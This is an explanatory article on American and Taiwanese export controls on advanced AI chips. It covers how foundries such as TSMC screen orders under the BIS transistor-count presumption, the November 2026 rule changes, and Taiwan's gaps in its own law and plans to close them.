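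The Shanghai company could try to lower the chip's performance density by using a larger die. At a TPP of 4,000, the chip would need more than 2,500 square millimetres of logic, about three times the area of the H200's die, to fall outside 3A090 altogether. It would be easier to make the chip less powerful, because with a TPP of 1,500 it would fall outside 3A090.a and 3A090.b whatever its size. TSMC would still need a licence if the customer's Entity List entry carried footnote 1 or 4, or if TSMC knew that the chips were for a Chinese supercomputer.

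The company might also lie about the chip's performance, or order through a front company in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in January 2025 that it had seen persistent attempts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. BIS therefore now makes foundries presume that many advanced logic chips fall under 3A090 until an approved company attests that they do not.

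### What Taiwanese and Korean law can add

American law already applies to most of what TSMC and Samsung could sell to Chinese AI companies, so a second set of controls would be nearly redundant for those two companies. Both have strong reason to comply with the American rules, because BIS can bar a company from dealing in anything subject to the EAR, and a leading foundry could hardly work without American machines, software and spare parts.

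A small trading company in Taipei that resells servers may have no American business to lose. BIS can investigate it, but American officials can't search its warehouse or arrest its director in Taiwan without local authority. BIS works with local authorities in some places, such as the United Arab Emirates, where it has an export control officer. American courts can impose prison terms of up to 20 years, but only on people who are brought before them. Taiwanese or Korean prosecutors can act if the sale also breaks their own country's law.

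The penalties so far fit this pattern. The Seagate settlement was the largest standalone administrative penalty in BIS's history. Hamamoto also describes a settlement of about US$252 million in February 2026 with the equipment maker Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary, which had sent American machines to South Korea for assembly and then on to a listed Chinese company. Both cases involved companies headquartered in the United States, where BIS could pursue them.

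Local law also makes it easier to stop shipments at customs. A shipment from Taiwan to China through Malaysia never passes an American port, so American customs officers have no declaration to check. Taiwanese officers do have one, and they can hold the goods if Taiwanese law requires a permit for them. Without such a law, they could share information with Washington but would have less reason to stop the shipment.

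Taiwan's and South Korea's own laws can also cover a production line that uses no qualifying American technology, which the foreign direct product rule does not. This gap in the rule is probably small now, because BIS considers it extremely hard to make chips above its thresholds without American technology, software or tools. The gap would grow if toolmakers outside the United States replaced the American technology in their machines.

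Where American rules don't apply, China can keep buying until other countries' controls take effect, as it did with chip-making equipment in 2023. Japan and the Netherlands announced controls on this equipment in March, but Japan's took effect only in July and the Netherlands' in September. Chinese imports of chip-making equipment rose to US$5 billion in June and July, from US$2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a Financial Times analysis that CSIS cites. Most of the equipment came from the Netherlands and Japan.

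But national controls can miss goods made abroad. In 2019 Japan tightened licensing for exports of some chip-making chemicals to South Korea, and Japanese companies moved production to subsidiaries there. Japan had no foreign direct product rule to stop them. Taiwanese or Korean law would therefore work better alongside the American rule than in place of it.

CSIS found in March 2025 that neither Taiwan nor South Korea had a meaningful equivalent of that rule. Both could control goods outside internationally agreed lists and restrict named buyers, though with narrower powers than BIS has. Their end-use controls covered only weapons of mass destruction and military uses. According to CSIS, no ally had publicly put end-user controls on Chinese AI and chip companies as Washington had. Taiwan did so in June 2025, when it added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers.

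A control that a country's own government adopts may also be easier to defend at home than instructions from a foreign agency, because companies can challenge it in their own courts and voters can remove the politicians responsible. But China can then hold that government directly responsible. In 2022, China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned that Dutch alignment with American controls would have consequences. Taiwan or South Korea might reasonably prefer to let its companies obey American law and let the United States take the blame.

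American law can bind these chips only as long as Washington keeps its rules. In September 2025 BIS extended several of its end-user controls to companies at least half owned by listed parties, then in November suspended the change for a year. Hamamoto reports that Washington and Beijing have since announced that the suspension will last until 10 January 2027. The H200 policy was another reversal. Taiwan and South Korea can also reverse their policies, but a change in Washington would not automatically remove their restrictions. Even if BIS dropped every rule against Huawei, TSMC would still need Taiwan's permission to supply the company.

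## How does a foundry decide whether it may make a chip for a customer?

A foundry may know very little about who will use the chips it makes. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, found a logic die made by TSMC in one of Huawei's AI chips, an Ascend 910B. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of the American rules. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the bitcoin-mining machine maker Bitmain, had ordered the dies. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei.

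CSIS reported in March 2025, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei had all of them. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the American institute RAND, estimated nearly 3 million. Even the lower figure roughly equals the number of H200s that Chinese companies had on order around the end of 2025, although each die is much weaker than an H200.

Washington first sent an order to TSMC alone instead of issuing a new regulation. TSMC then told its mainland customers that from 11 November 2024 it would stop shipping them 7-nanometre chips used for graphics and AI. Chinese designers worried that the ban would spread to ordinary processors, self-driving chips and phone chips, according to Macao News' *China's tech firms brace for more restrictions*, and two years later much of that happened.

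Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of US$1 billion or more, because BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of its illegal sales. BIS announced no penalty in the months that followed. It had added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025, in a batch of 16 additions in China and Singapore. A listing only stops a company that BIS already suspects, so BIS also needed a test that a foundry could apply to a customer with a clean record.

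### Why BIS counts transistors

The limits on AI chips are based on performance, which a foundry mostly learns about from the customer. In 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told foundries to be suspicious of any product that had both high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more than 50 billion transistors, whatever the customer said about it. By January 2025, BIS had concluded that this was not enough, because chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the performance limits and foundries had no guidance on those.

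It is also hard for a foundry to check the customer's figures. Its contract may forbid it to analyse the design files, and even with the files it can be hard to work out how fast the finished chip will be. But the foundry always knows the node, because it runs the process. It can also work out the transistor count, with help from the packaging company if that is a separate firm. BIS therefore based its new test on the node and the transistor count.

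The count is an approximation:

**approximated transistor count = transistors the process can fit per square millimetre × die area**

If a 7-nanometre process fits 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, a die of 600 square millimetres counts as having 54 billion transistors, even if the designer has left part of the silicon empty. The limits apply to the total for the finished package, so a designer can't get below them by splitting one large die into two smaller ones and packaging them together.

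### The procedure since January 2025

The January 2025 rule turns the test into a presumption against the customer. A foundry that receives an order goes through roughly these steps:

1. It checks whether the chip is a logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or with non-planar transistors. If it is neither, the presumption doesn't apply, and only the ordinary controls on goods, buyers and uses remain.
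2. If the chip meets that description, the foundry must presume that it belongs in 3A090.a, the category for the most powerful AI chips, and that it is for data centres.
3. The foundry can drop the presumption if the designer is "approved" or "authorised", two kinds of status that BIS created for this purpose.
4. It can also drop the presumption if the transistor count is low enough. The foundry can attest to the count if it packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Otherwise, an approved packaging and test company can do so.
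5. If none of this works, the foundry must treat the chip as a 3A090.a chip and get a licence wherever 3A090.a chips need one.

Under step 2, a chip is presumed to be for data centres. Until the foundry overcomes that presumption, even an ordinary product cannot use the exemption for non-data-centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800.

Note 1 to 3A090.a contains the transistor limits. BIS set them out as follows:

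| Finished chip | Transistor count must be below |
|---|---|
| With or without HBM | 30 billion |
| Without HBM, exported in 2027 | 35 billion |
| Without HBM, exported in 2029 or later | 40 billion |

BIS's explanation of the note gives no separate figure for 2028. BIS presumably set the higher limits because phone and computer processors gain transistors with each generation.

Even when the presumption no longer applies, a foundry still needs a licence to ship a chip if it knows that the chip's real performance puts it in 3A090 or that the customer is Huawei.

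### Approved and authorised designers

An approved designer is one that the American government has vetted. The original list had 33 companies, among them Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Taiwan's MediaTek and Realtek. A committee of several agencies decides on applications by looking at the applicant's ownership, its record on export controls, its ability to prevent diversion and the controls in its home country. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China can't apply, because BIS thinks they could come under heavy pressure to give a foundry false information.

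A similar list of 24 packaging and test companies includes Amkor, ASE, TSMC and Samsung, along with smaller Korean companies such as Doosan Tesna and Nepes.

Authorised status is much easier to get, at least until the end of 2026. The designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country from BIS's groups A:1 and A:5, which include Japan, South Korea and most of Europe. Neither the designer nor its ultimate parent may be located in China or another embargoed country. The designer must also agree to give the foundry information, including what it bought and in what quantity, which the foundry reports to BIS every quarter.

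The report comes with a questionnaire about the customer. The foundry must check whether the company is genuine and whether any party to the deal is on an American restricted list. It must also look for signs of diversion, such as a freight company named as the final destination or a buyer who seems to be paying too much. If an answer looks suspicious, the foundry must investigate before it goes ahead. BIS gave this work to the foundries because only a few of them can make such chips, while many companies design them.

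These steps would probably have stopped Sophgo. As a Chinese company, it could be neither approved nor authorised. At 90 million transistors per square millimetre, any die larger than 333 square millimetres has more than 30 billion transistors. The Ascend 910B's die is well above that size, and TSMC would therefore have needed a licence.

A front company in Taiwan or Germany would have had a better chance, because it would have become authorised automatically, without BIS vetting it first. The questionnaire or a later report to BIS might have exposed it, but by then TSMC could already have shipped dies. BIS intended this automatic status to be temporary.

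### A small chip can still be a controlled chip

BIS wrote that a chip below the transistor limit is very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip. That is right for the largest chips, but the performance limits also cover much smaller ones, as a rough calculation with the H200 shows. It has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,832, or about 198 TPP per billion transistors. A scaled-down chip with the same ratio would reach:

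- a TPP of 4,800 with about 24 billion transistors
- a TPP of 1,600 with about 8 billion transistors

Either chip would be in 3A090.a if it was for data centres, the second because its performance density would still be about 19, far above the limit of 5.92. Yet both are below 30 billion transistors, so an attested count would have overcome the presumption for both. (Real chips don't scale this neatly, since some parts of a design take up the same space whatever its size.)

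The transistor count thus partly reopened the gap that BIS had closed with its density limits in 2023. Once the presumption was gone, the foundry again had to judge the chip's performance from what it could learn about the design. That works if the customer is honest, but a dishonest customer could describe a small AI chip as something else, and the transistor count would not reveal the deception.

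According to The Business Times' *TSMC reportedly tightens China AI chip curbs*, a source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers could still use TSMC's advanced 7-nanometre process until 19 November 2026. Reuters couldn't verify under what arrangements. The chips may have been entirely within the limits. TSMC had been allowed to check the computing power and other features of certain Chinese designs itself.

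### What BIS removed in November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that took effect on 19 November, is mostly about data centres, but it also has provisions on foundries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists three routes to computing power that the rule is meant to close: renting chips abroad, diverting them through third countries, and having Chinese designs made at foreign foundries. The foundry provisions deal with the third.

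For the third route, BIS no longer lets the foundry or an approved packager use the transistor count to overcome the presumption if the designer is located in one of the listed countries or has its ultimate parent there. The National Law Review (2026) gives the list as country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. D:5 covers countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The other two groups include Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff noted when BIS first applied chip controls to them in 2023.

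A designer from these countries now has to be approved or authorised. Chinese companies can't be either, so a foundry needs a licence for every chip it makes for them at 16/14 nanometres or below. A start-up headquartered in Singapore can't be authorised, because Singapore is in neither A:1 nor A:5, but it can apply for approval. A design company in Shanghai with a European parent can't rely on the transistor count, and neither can a company in Europe with a Shanghai parent, because either location or ownership is enough to rule it out.

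Under the second change, a foundry now needs a licence to ship a 3A090.a chip anywhere in the world, even to a customer in Japan or the United States, if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised. The January 2025 rule had relied on the worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS then did not fully enforce, so in practice the presumption had mattered mostly for chips going to restricted countries or to companies headquartered there.

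The 16/14-nanometre presumption is almost two years old. The November rule changed the ways to overcome it, although Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* presents the presumption itself as part of that rule. The regulatory text quoted in The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) still allows an approved designer to attest to a chip's performance.

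### The deadline of 31 December 2026

Automatic authorisation is due to end on 31 December 2026. BIS originally set the last day as 13 April, but *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it. The extension gave designers more time to apply for approval and BIS more time to process the applications.

After that date, a designer is authorised only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days after applying. A company that applies on 31 December keeps its status until 29 June 2027, while one that applied on 1 October keeps it only until 30 March. A designer that expected a slow decision therefore had a reason to apply late, which makes it harder for the agency to spread out the work.

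Approval doesn't appear to be automatic, since BIS's paperwork estimates for the extension allowed for 75 more requests for its opinion but only 20 more approved designers.

### Three customers

Suppose TSMC has orders from three designers, none of them on a restricted list.

The first is a Chinese phone company that designs its own processor. The chip has no HBM, and its die measures 110 square millimetres. The process fits 150 million transistors into each square millimetre, so the chip counts as having 16.5 billion. Before 19 November, TSMC could package it in Taiwan, attest to the transistor count and ship it to China without a licence. TSMC now needs a licence for the same chip, whatever the count, because the designer is Chinese. Nothing changes for this company at the end of December.

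A rival phone company that buys its processors from Qualcomm or MediaTek doesn't have this problem, since both are approved designers. So the rule puts Chinese companies that design their own phone chips at a disadvantage against those that buy American or Taiwanese chips.

The second designer, a small Taiwanese company that is not on the approved list, has designed an AI chip with 60 billion transistors and HBM for a customer in Taiwan. The chip has too many transistors to qualify on that basis, so whether TSMC may make it depends on the designer's status. As before 19 November, the company is authorised as long as it supplies the information for TSMC's quarterly reports. From January it must also have an application for approval pending. If BIS rejects the application, or the 180 days run out, TSMC will need a licence even to deliver the chip within Taiwan.

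The third is an Israeli start-up with a similar AI chip, which TSMC would ship to Israel. Before 19 November, TSMC could do so because BIS had not been enforcing a licence requirement for that destination. Since then, TSMC has needed a licence unless the start-up is already approved. Holland & Knight single out Israel because an Israeli designer can't become authorised and so gets no transition period. It can apply for approval, but it has to wait for the answer.

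| Designer and chip | Before 19 November 2026 | From 19 November | From January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese phone chip, 16.5 billion transistors, to China | No licence, if TSMC attests to the count | Licence | Licence |
| Unlisted Taiwanese AI chip, 60 billion, within Taiwan | No licence | No licence, with quarterly reports | No licence for 180 days after applying, then only if approved |
| Israeli AI chip, 60 billion, to Israel | No licence in practice | Licence unless approved | Licence unless approved |

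It is less clear whether an Israeli designer with a small chip can use the transistor count. Israel is in group D:4, one of the groups whose designers can no longer use it, but in 2023 BIS exempted Israel from the chip controls on that group. BIS describes the affected designers as those in places that need a licence to receive advanced chips, which suggests that Israel keeps its exemption and the designer could still use the count. A careful foundry might want BIS to confirm that before shipping.

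### Orders on hold

Within days of the rule's release, TSMC and Samsung told Chinese customers that they were suspending some deliveries while they applied for licences. The Financial Times first reported this, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*. The suspended deliveries include phone chips, and TSMC makes phone processors for Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo. Samsung's Chinese customers include ByteDance and Kunlun, Baidu's AI chip company, but the Financial Times did not establish that either company's orders were suspended.

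Two people familiar with TSMC's internal guidance told Reuters that the company has halted the affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets an American licence. They said it generally limits Chinese designers to its 28- and 40-nanometre processes, and that chips made on those processes must not use HBM or need advanced packaging. These last two conditions are stricter than the presumption, which doesn't apply to ordinary planar chips at such old nodes, but they make it harder to build an AI chip by joining many older dies together. The Business Times notes that most leading AI chips use 7-nanometre processes or smaller, so a designer limited to 28 nanometres has little chance of competing with them.

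TSMC's staff must also look more closely at customers' locations, parent companies, large shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes. The same applies to orders through subsidiaries and intermediaries, including those in Taiwan, the United States, Europe and Japan. TSMC said only that it knew of the new rules and would comply with them as applicable.

The checks have also held up orders from non-Chinese designers. A source quoted by Nikkei Asia complained that the rule reached far beyond data centres to phone processors, self-driving chips and other consumer electronics, and would hit many start-ups in Asia. Tom's Hardware points out that the 16- and 14-nanometre nodes are about ten years old and common in televisions and cars. Neither the number of orders on hold nor the expected length of the reviews is public.

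In South Korea, the concern is about customers in third countries. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes the approved-packager route as a fast track for chip designers outside the United States and China. BIS has narrowed the route to stop Chinese companies from ordering through shell companies in places such as South-East Asia. Genuine chip designers there also lose access to it, so Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies may lose some business.

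Critics are right that the rule covers consumer chips. A phone processor with 16.5 billion transistors and no HBM is a poor substitute for an H200, and TSMC could have established that in a routine check under the 2025 procedure. Defenders of the rule reply that Washington will license such chips. An industry insider told the Financial Times that approval was likely for phone processors, but that the process could seriously delay production.

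That is one anonymous prediction, and the written policy only partly supports it. BIS presumes denial for 3A090.a chips shipped to China from Taiwan, so it could approve a phone chip only by accepting that it isn't the data-centre chip the foundry must presume it to be. That should be easy to show for most phone processors, but it will be harder for a self-driving chip, which runs AI models and may have far more computing power.

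Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a 30-day grace period for qualifying shipments already on the way when the rule took effect, which would end around 19 December. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and could restore a route for consumer chips, for example by again letting foundries attest to small chips without HBM. But a Chinese designer could use such an exemption to order small AI chips and add memory later, so BIS would need to know who was packaging them.

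## What does Taiwan restrict under its own law?

TSMC is holding back Chinese orders because of American law. Taiwan also has export controls, but they are mainly meant to keep goods out of weapons programmes, and in early December 2026 they did not cover AI chips as a category. The government has promised Washington that it will close this gap. It could do so by changing its list of controlled goods, but some legislators want a new law with longer prison sentences.

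### Which exports need a permit

Exports from Taiwan are normally unrestricted, but Article 13 of the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Foreign Trade Act* (2019) requires a permit for "strategic high-tech goods". The ministry decides which goods qualify. Its notice *戰略性高科技貨品種類、特定戰略性高科技貨品種類及輸出管制地區* (2022) includes everything on its lists of military goods and of dual-use goods and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. It also includes any other product that the buyer might use to develop or make weapons.

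The ministry can apply this second test without evidence of a weapons programme if a deal has any one of eight features listed in the notice. Most are warning signs, such as a buyer who won't explain what the goods are for, but the first is that the buyer is on the ministry's list of restricted buyers. An ordinary controller chip can therefore go to most Chinese companies without a permit, but not to Huawei, which is on the list.

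Taiwan belongs to none of the four international groups that coordinate export controls, though it bases its own lists on theirs, according to BIS's *Taiwan Export Control Information*. Taiwan's list does not include 3A090, the American category for AI chips, as the law professor Lin Ching-fu told a legislative hearing on 2 November 2026 (呂, *管制晶片走私中國 應增加罰則並管制軟體*).

The list does cover some of what is needed to make advanced chips. In November 2025 the ministry proposed 18 new items, including masks for extreme-ultraviolet lithography and technology for developing gate-all-around transistors, the type used at the newest nodes (張, *經濟部預告18項戰略性高科技貨品出口管制 嚴防尖端技術轉為軍用*). The changes took effect on 11 February 2026 (Global Trade Alert, *Update of dual-use goods and technology list and general military goods list*, 2025). A Taiwanese company therefore needs a permit to export technology for developing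 these transistors, but not to export a finished AI chip that contains them, unless the buyer or the deal triggers the weapons test.

### Huawei, SMIC and the permit desk

In June 2025, the ministry added 601 parties, including Huawei and SMIC, to its list of restricted buyers. The additions brought the total to 10,844 (WorldECR, *Taiwan adds China’s Huawei and SMIC to its export control list*, 2025). The list also includes the Taliban and al-Qaeda (AP, *Taiwan adds China’s Huawei and SMIC to export control list*, 2025). Taiwanese technology companies saw little impact because they had already pulled back from Huawei and SMIC, according to TrendForce's *Taiwan Adds Huawei and SMIC to Export Control List* (2025).

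The listing requires exporters to get a permit but does not ban exports. The Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2023) require an exporter to apply to the ministry's International Trade Administration with the transaction documents and a written assurance about the final user and use. A permit normally lasts six months and can cover several shipments. Companies with an approved internal compliance programme can get a three-year permit that covers many buyers.

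The official flowchart, 貿易署's *戰略性高科技貨品(SHTC)輸出許可證審查作業流程圖* (2024), allows three working days for an ordinary application. If the buyer is on the restricted list or looks doubtful, the review is much longer:

1. The authority responsible for the product has ten working days to say whether the declared use makes sense for those goods.
2. Taiwan's offices abroad or other agencies have fifteen working days to check the buyer and the final use.
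3. The trade administration collects these opinions, together with that of an American unit that helps with checks.
4. If officials disagree about the risk of weapons proliferation, the case goes to a meeting of several agencies.

So American officials can already comment on difficult Taiwanese permits. But the flowchart's test is whether the export could contribute to weapons proliferation. The flowchart has no separate step for AI or supercomputers, and no equivalent of the presumption of denial that BIS applies to 3A090.a chips shipped from Taiwan to China. A Taiwanese official could probably refuse to let an AI chip go to Huawei on military grounds, but would have to justify the refusal on those grounds.

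### Why the destination decides the penalty

Anyone who exports strategic goods to a "restricted region" without a permit faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to NT$3 million, about US$95,000. For other destinations, the penalty is usually administrative. The trade administration can fine the exporter between NT$60,000 and NT$3 million, suspend its trading for up to a year, or cancel its registration.

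Mainland China is a restricted region for only 12 kinds of wafer-making equipment, such as lithography and etching machines. This limit still applied in January 2026, according to EY's *安永稅務焦點* (2026). A trader who sends a lithography machine to Shanghai without a permit can therefore go to prison, while one who sends a quantum computer there without a permit risks only an administrative penalty. Based on the wording of the notice, an unlicensed sale of AI chips to Huawei also seems to risk only an administrative penalty.

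The ministry once treated China as a restricted region more generally. In 2012 it proposed to keep restrictions only on the equipment, according to *China to be removed from high-tech trade watch list* (2012). Asked in June 2026 why the list stopped at 12 items, the head of the trade administration said they were meant to protect Taiwan's competitive advantage. Chung Chia-pin, a legislator from the governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), added that Taiwanese companies used to send chips to China for assembly and sale to the United States, and that they wanted that trade but didn't want China to learn how to make advanced wafers. *AI晶片輸中管制加嚴* (2026), from 聯合新聞網, the website of Taiwan's United Daily News, reported the exchange.

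### The Keelung case

The gap became a practical problem in May 2026, when prosecutors in the port city of Keelung sought to detain three people suspected of smuggling AI servers. It was Taiwan's first crackdown on semiconductor smuggling, according to Taipei Times' *Prosecutors seek to detain trio over AI chip smuggling* (2026). The three allegedly bought Super Micro servers with Nvidia chips in Taiwan and made false declarations to ship them to China, Hong Kong and Macau. At least one shipment had travelled through Japan and Hong Kong, and the authorities seized about 50 more servers after the arrests, according to The Insider's *Тайвань сделает уголовным преступлением вывоз ИИ-чипов в Китай вслед за ограничениями США*.

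Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* reported that Taiwanese prosecutors eventually indicted nine people. The case involves 74 servers with Nvidia B300 chips, or nearly 600 chips if each server holds eight. The charges are forgery and breach of trust, because sending the servers to China was not a crime in Taiwan. American prosecutors could charge the diversion itself in the separate case over Super Micro servers.

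The Keelung prosecutors stressed that the defendants knew about the American restrictions. That may help explain why they would lie, but breaking an American export rule is not an offence under Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act. If the buyer had not been on the restricted list and the exporters had truthfully declared the servers and their destination, they would not have needed a permit and probably would not have committed a crime.

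### What Taiwan promised in Article 5.2

In February 2026 Taiwan promised to close most of these gaps in return for lower American tariffs. The promise is in the *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, signed by the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO), the two offices that handle relations in place of embassies. Article 5.2 covers export controls, and its first six paragraphs are the ones relevant to chips.

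| Paragraph | Taiwan's duty | Taiwanese law in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Align with American export controls in force, and ensure that nobody backfills or undermines them | Lists based on those of the international groups, without 3A090 |
| 2 | Add measures against diversion of advanced chips, chip-making equipment, machine tools and advanced computing items to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | China is a restricted region for 12 kinds of equipment; Russia is not one at all |
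| 3 | Align its rules with American ones, particularly the foreign direct product rule for semiconductors | No equivalent of that rule |
| 4 | Enforce against export violations and smuggling, by both administrative and criminal means | Both exist, but prison mostly depends on a restricted destination |
| 5 | Start legal reforms to allow catch-all controls for national security, beyond weapons of mass destruction, and controls on intangible technology | Catch-all controls for weapons; some technology on the list |
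| 6 | Consult Washington on restricting deals with parties on the American Entity List and Treasury sanctions lists | Its own list of restricted buyers |

A catch-all control restricts unlisted goods because of who would receive them or how they would be used. Taiwan has had one since 2004, but it applies only when the concern is weapons. The broader version in paragraph 5 could let the ministry block the export of an unlisted server to a Chinese AI laboratory with no known weapons work.

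Intangible technology, such as design files and technical advice, can leave the country by email. Taiwan already puts some software and technology on its control list, but Lin told the hearing that the Foreign Trade Act may not authorise this because the Act is about goods. If he is right, an exporter could challenge such a control in court, and the ministry would need an amendment to the Act rather than just adding items to the list.

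The duty to align with the American foreign direct product rule is harder to interpret, because "align" could mean two things. Taiwan could write a similar rule and claim control over chips made abroad with Taiwanese technology. Or it could require permits for the same chips that the American rule covers, but only when they leave Taiwan. The second would be much easier to enforce, and would probably have been enough in the Keelung case.

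Paragraph 1 also ties Taiwan to whatever American controls are in force at the time, so Taiwan has less to align with if Washington relaxes one.

The agreement has no tribunal. If one side thinks the other has broken a promise, it can review the terms and act under its own law, and either side can withdraw with six months' notice. Washington also promises to consider Taiwan's conduct on security when deciding on tariff exemptions, so Taiwan has a commercial reason to comply.

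None of these duties is legally in force. The agreement must first go to Taiwan's legislature for review, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. On 26 November 2026, Vice-Premier Cheng Li-chiun said the government would send it there only after Washington had completed a trade investigation and confirmed the promised 15% tariff. The US hearing begins on 25 January 2027, and Cheng expected a final report in January or February, according to 聯合新聞網's *等了一年…零關稅美製車何時上路* (2026).

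Even then, approval isn't certain, because the opposition Kuomintang (KMT) and a smaller party together hold a majority in the legislature, and the KMT has a different plan for chip exports. *KMT to propose legislative oversight for advanced chip technology exports* (Wang and Shih, 2026) describes a KMT bill that would limit the scale of overseas factories and require the legislature's approval before advanced chip technology goes to any country, including the United States.

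### A longer list or a new law

The government can act on AI chips without waiting for the agreement. Article 13 of the Foreign Trade Act lets the ministry decide by public notice which goods need permits and which regions are restricted. On 12 October 2026 the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, told Bloomberg that the ministry would add AI servers and cutting-edge chips to the list, after which shipping them to China would be a crime. Kung gave no date in the interview, which The Straits Times carried in *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*.

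The ministry had been moving slowly for months. Kung told legislators in June that work on the change had begun. In September he told reporters that the ministry was largely ready but would follow the security agencies, as 聯合新聞網's *高階晶片及伺服器管制收緊方案* reported. On 6 December the ministry still said only that it was studying wider controls and talking to affected companies, according to NOWnews今日新聞's *美緊盯輝達晶片走私*.

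Chung and other DPP legislators have proposed adding two articles to the Foreign Trade Act, according to 聯合新聞網's *我擬限制晶片、半導體關鍵材料及零組件出口至中國大陸*. This table compares them with the current law and the ministry's plan.

| | Law now | Ministry's plan | Legislators' bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Proposal, no date | Proposal, public hearing on 2 November 2026 |
| When a chip or server needs a permit for China | If the buyer is restricted or the deal shows another weapons warning sign | If it is an AI server or advanced chip on the list | If it is on a list of specified chips, which would also name wafer materials, components and equipment |
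| Maximum prison term for exporting without one | None in most cases | 5 years | 10 years |
| Maximum fine | NT$3 million | NT$3 million | NT$10 million |
| Routes through third countries | No specific offence | No specific offence | Same penalty as direct export |

If the ministry's plan added chips to the list without also making China a restricted region for them, an exporter without a permit would still face only an administrative penalty. The 2022 notice names neither Hong Kong nor Macau as a restricted region, so if the plan covered only the mainland, prosecutors might have to prove that servers sent to Hong Kong were bound for the mainland. The bill addresses this more directly by punishing resale and indirect shipment to the mainland.

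The fines are small in both versions. An H200 costs US$27,000, so a fine of NT$3 million equals the price of three or four chips, and one of NT$10 million equals the price of about twelve. Lin therefore wanted fines to rise with the value of the goods. The bill would at least let courts confiscate the proceeds.

Several lawyers and academics at the hearing thought the bill was unnecessary, because the ministry could restrict the same goods by issuing a notice and could adjust the list more quickly. Lawyers also wanted a clear distinction between exporters who help smugglers and those deceived by customers. They said small Taiwanese companies can hardly trace chips through every later sale. TSMC sent three people, who did not speak, according to 聯合新聞網's *綠委擬限制晶片、半導體材料及零組件出口至陸 台積電低調出席公聽會*.

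A notice is probably the better way to start, since it would have made the Keelung shipments a matter for customs. But the ministry can withdraw a notice on its own, and it would take a vote in the legislature to raise the five-year maximum sentence or, if Lin is right, to securely cover technology.

### Security, trade and pressure from two sides

The bill's sponsors mainly argue that chips smuggled to China could add to the military threat against Taiwan, because advanced chips can guide weapons and run military supercomputers. The ministry also says, in 聯合新聞網's *出口管制擬升級*, that ordinary commercial chips have turned up in drones and missiles. That is a reason for controls, but a list of AI chips can do little about these simpler weapons. A list long enough to stop ordinary chips too would cover a large part of Taiwan's normal trade.

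Listing AI chips should reduce trade only modestly further, because American law already restricts them and Taiwan's large manufacturers mostly comply. The ministry pointed out in November that these companies manufacture to order, so the American customer usually applies for the American licence. Small exporters and resellers would bear more of the burden, as they would need a Taiwanese permit and might face prison for a mistake. Liu Meng-chun, an economist at the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research in Taipei, expected the controls to cover about a quarter of chip types and doubted that Taiwan could fully enforce them.

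Taiwan has limited room to refuse the United States. Scholars warned in June that if Taiwan's legislature rejects the trade agreement, the United States could impose higher tariffs under a law that sets no upper limit (廖, 2026, *國會若否決台美協議恐遭美加稅*). Accepting the agreement wouldn't remove that risk, because it leaves the United States free to add tariffs for economic or national security. Taiwan would also take on lasting duties, while a later American government could withdraw the treatment Taiwan receives in return.

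Beijing condemned the listing of Huawei and SMIC in 2025, and Tom's Hardware expects the new controls to provoke it again. Wang Guo-chen, a colleague of Liu's, told the hearing that Taiwan should not be afraid. He argued that China's restrictions on rare earths have had limited effect because Chinese provinces need the export income, and that China buys few Taiwanese farm products. He was more worried about Taiwanese companies with business in China, which could face security reviews and blocking orders. A blocking order forbids a company to comply with a foreign restriction, so China could punish a company for obeying Taiwan's law.

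### Do the chips deter an attack?

Many people in Taiwan hope that the island's chip industry protects it from invasion, an idea called the silicon shield. In November the ministry defended its plan by saying that tighter controls would preserve the silicon shield. One could as easily argue that they would weaken it, if China's need for the chips is what deters an invasion.

If the shield works because China needs Taiwanese chips, export limits weaken it. A war would probably stop the factories, and China would lose less from that if it already couldn't buy their best chips. It might even gain relative to the United States, because losing TSMC would then hurt American AI developers much more than Chinese ones. Capturing the factories would be less useful, since they depend on foreign machines, software and spare parts. But China would still lose the Taiwanese chips that the controls don't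 cover, which Liu estimates are most types.

If Taiwan's "silicon shield" works because the United States and its partners need Taiwan's chips and would therefore help to defend it, export limits on China don't weaken the shield. Factories abroad could weaken it, because every advanced chip that TSMC makes in Arizona is one that Americans don't need from Taiwan. The KMT's proposed limits on overseas factories would do more to preserve this kind of shield than continued sales to China would.

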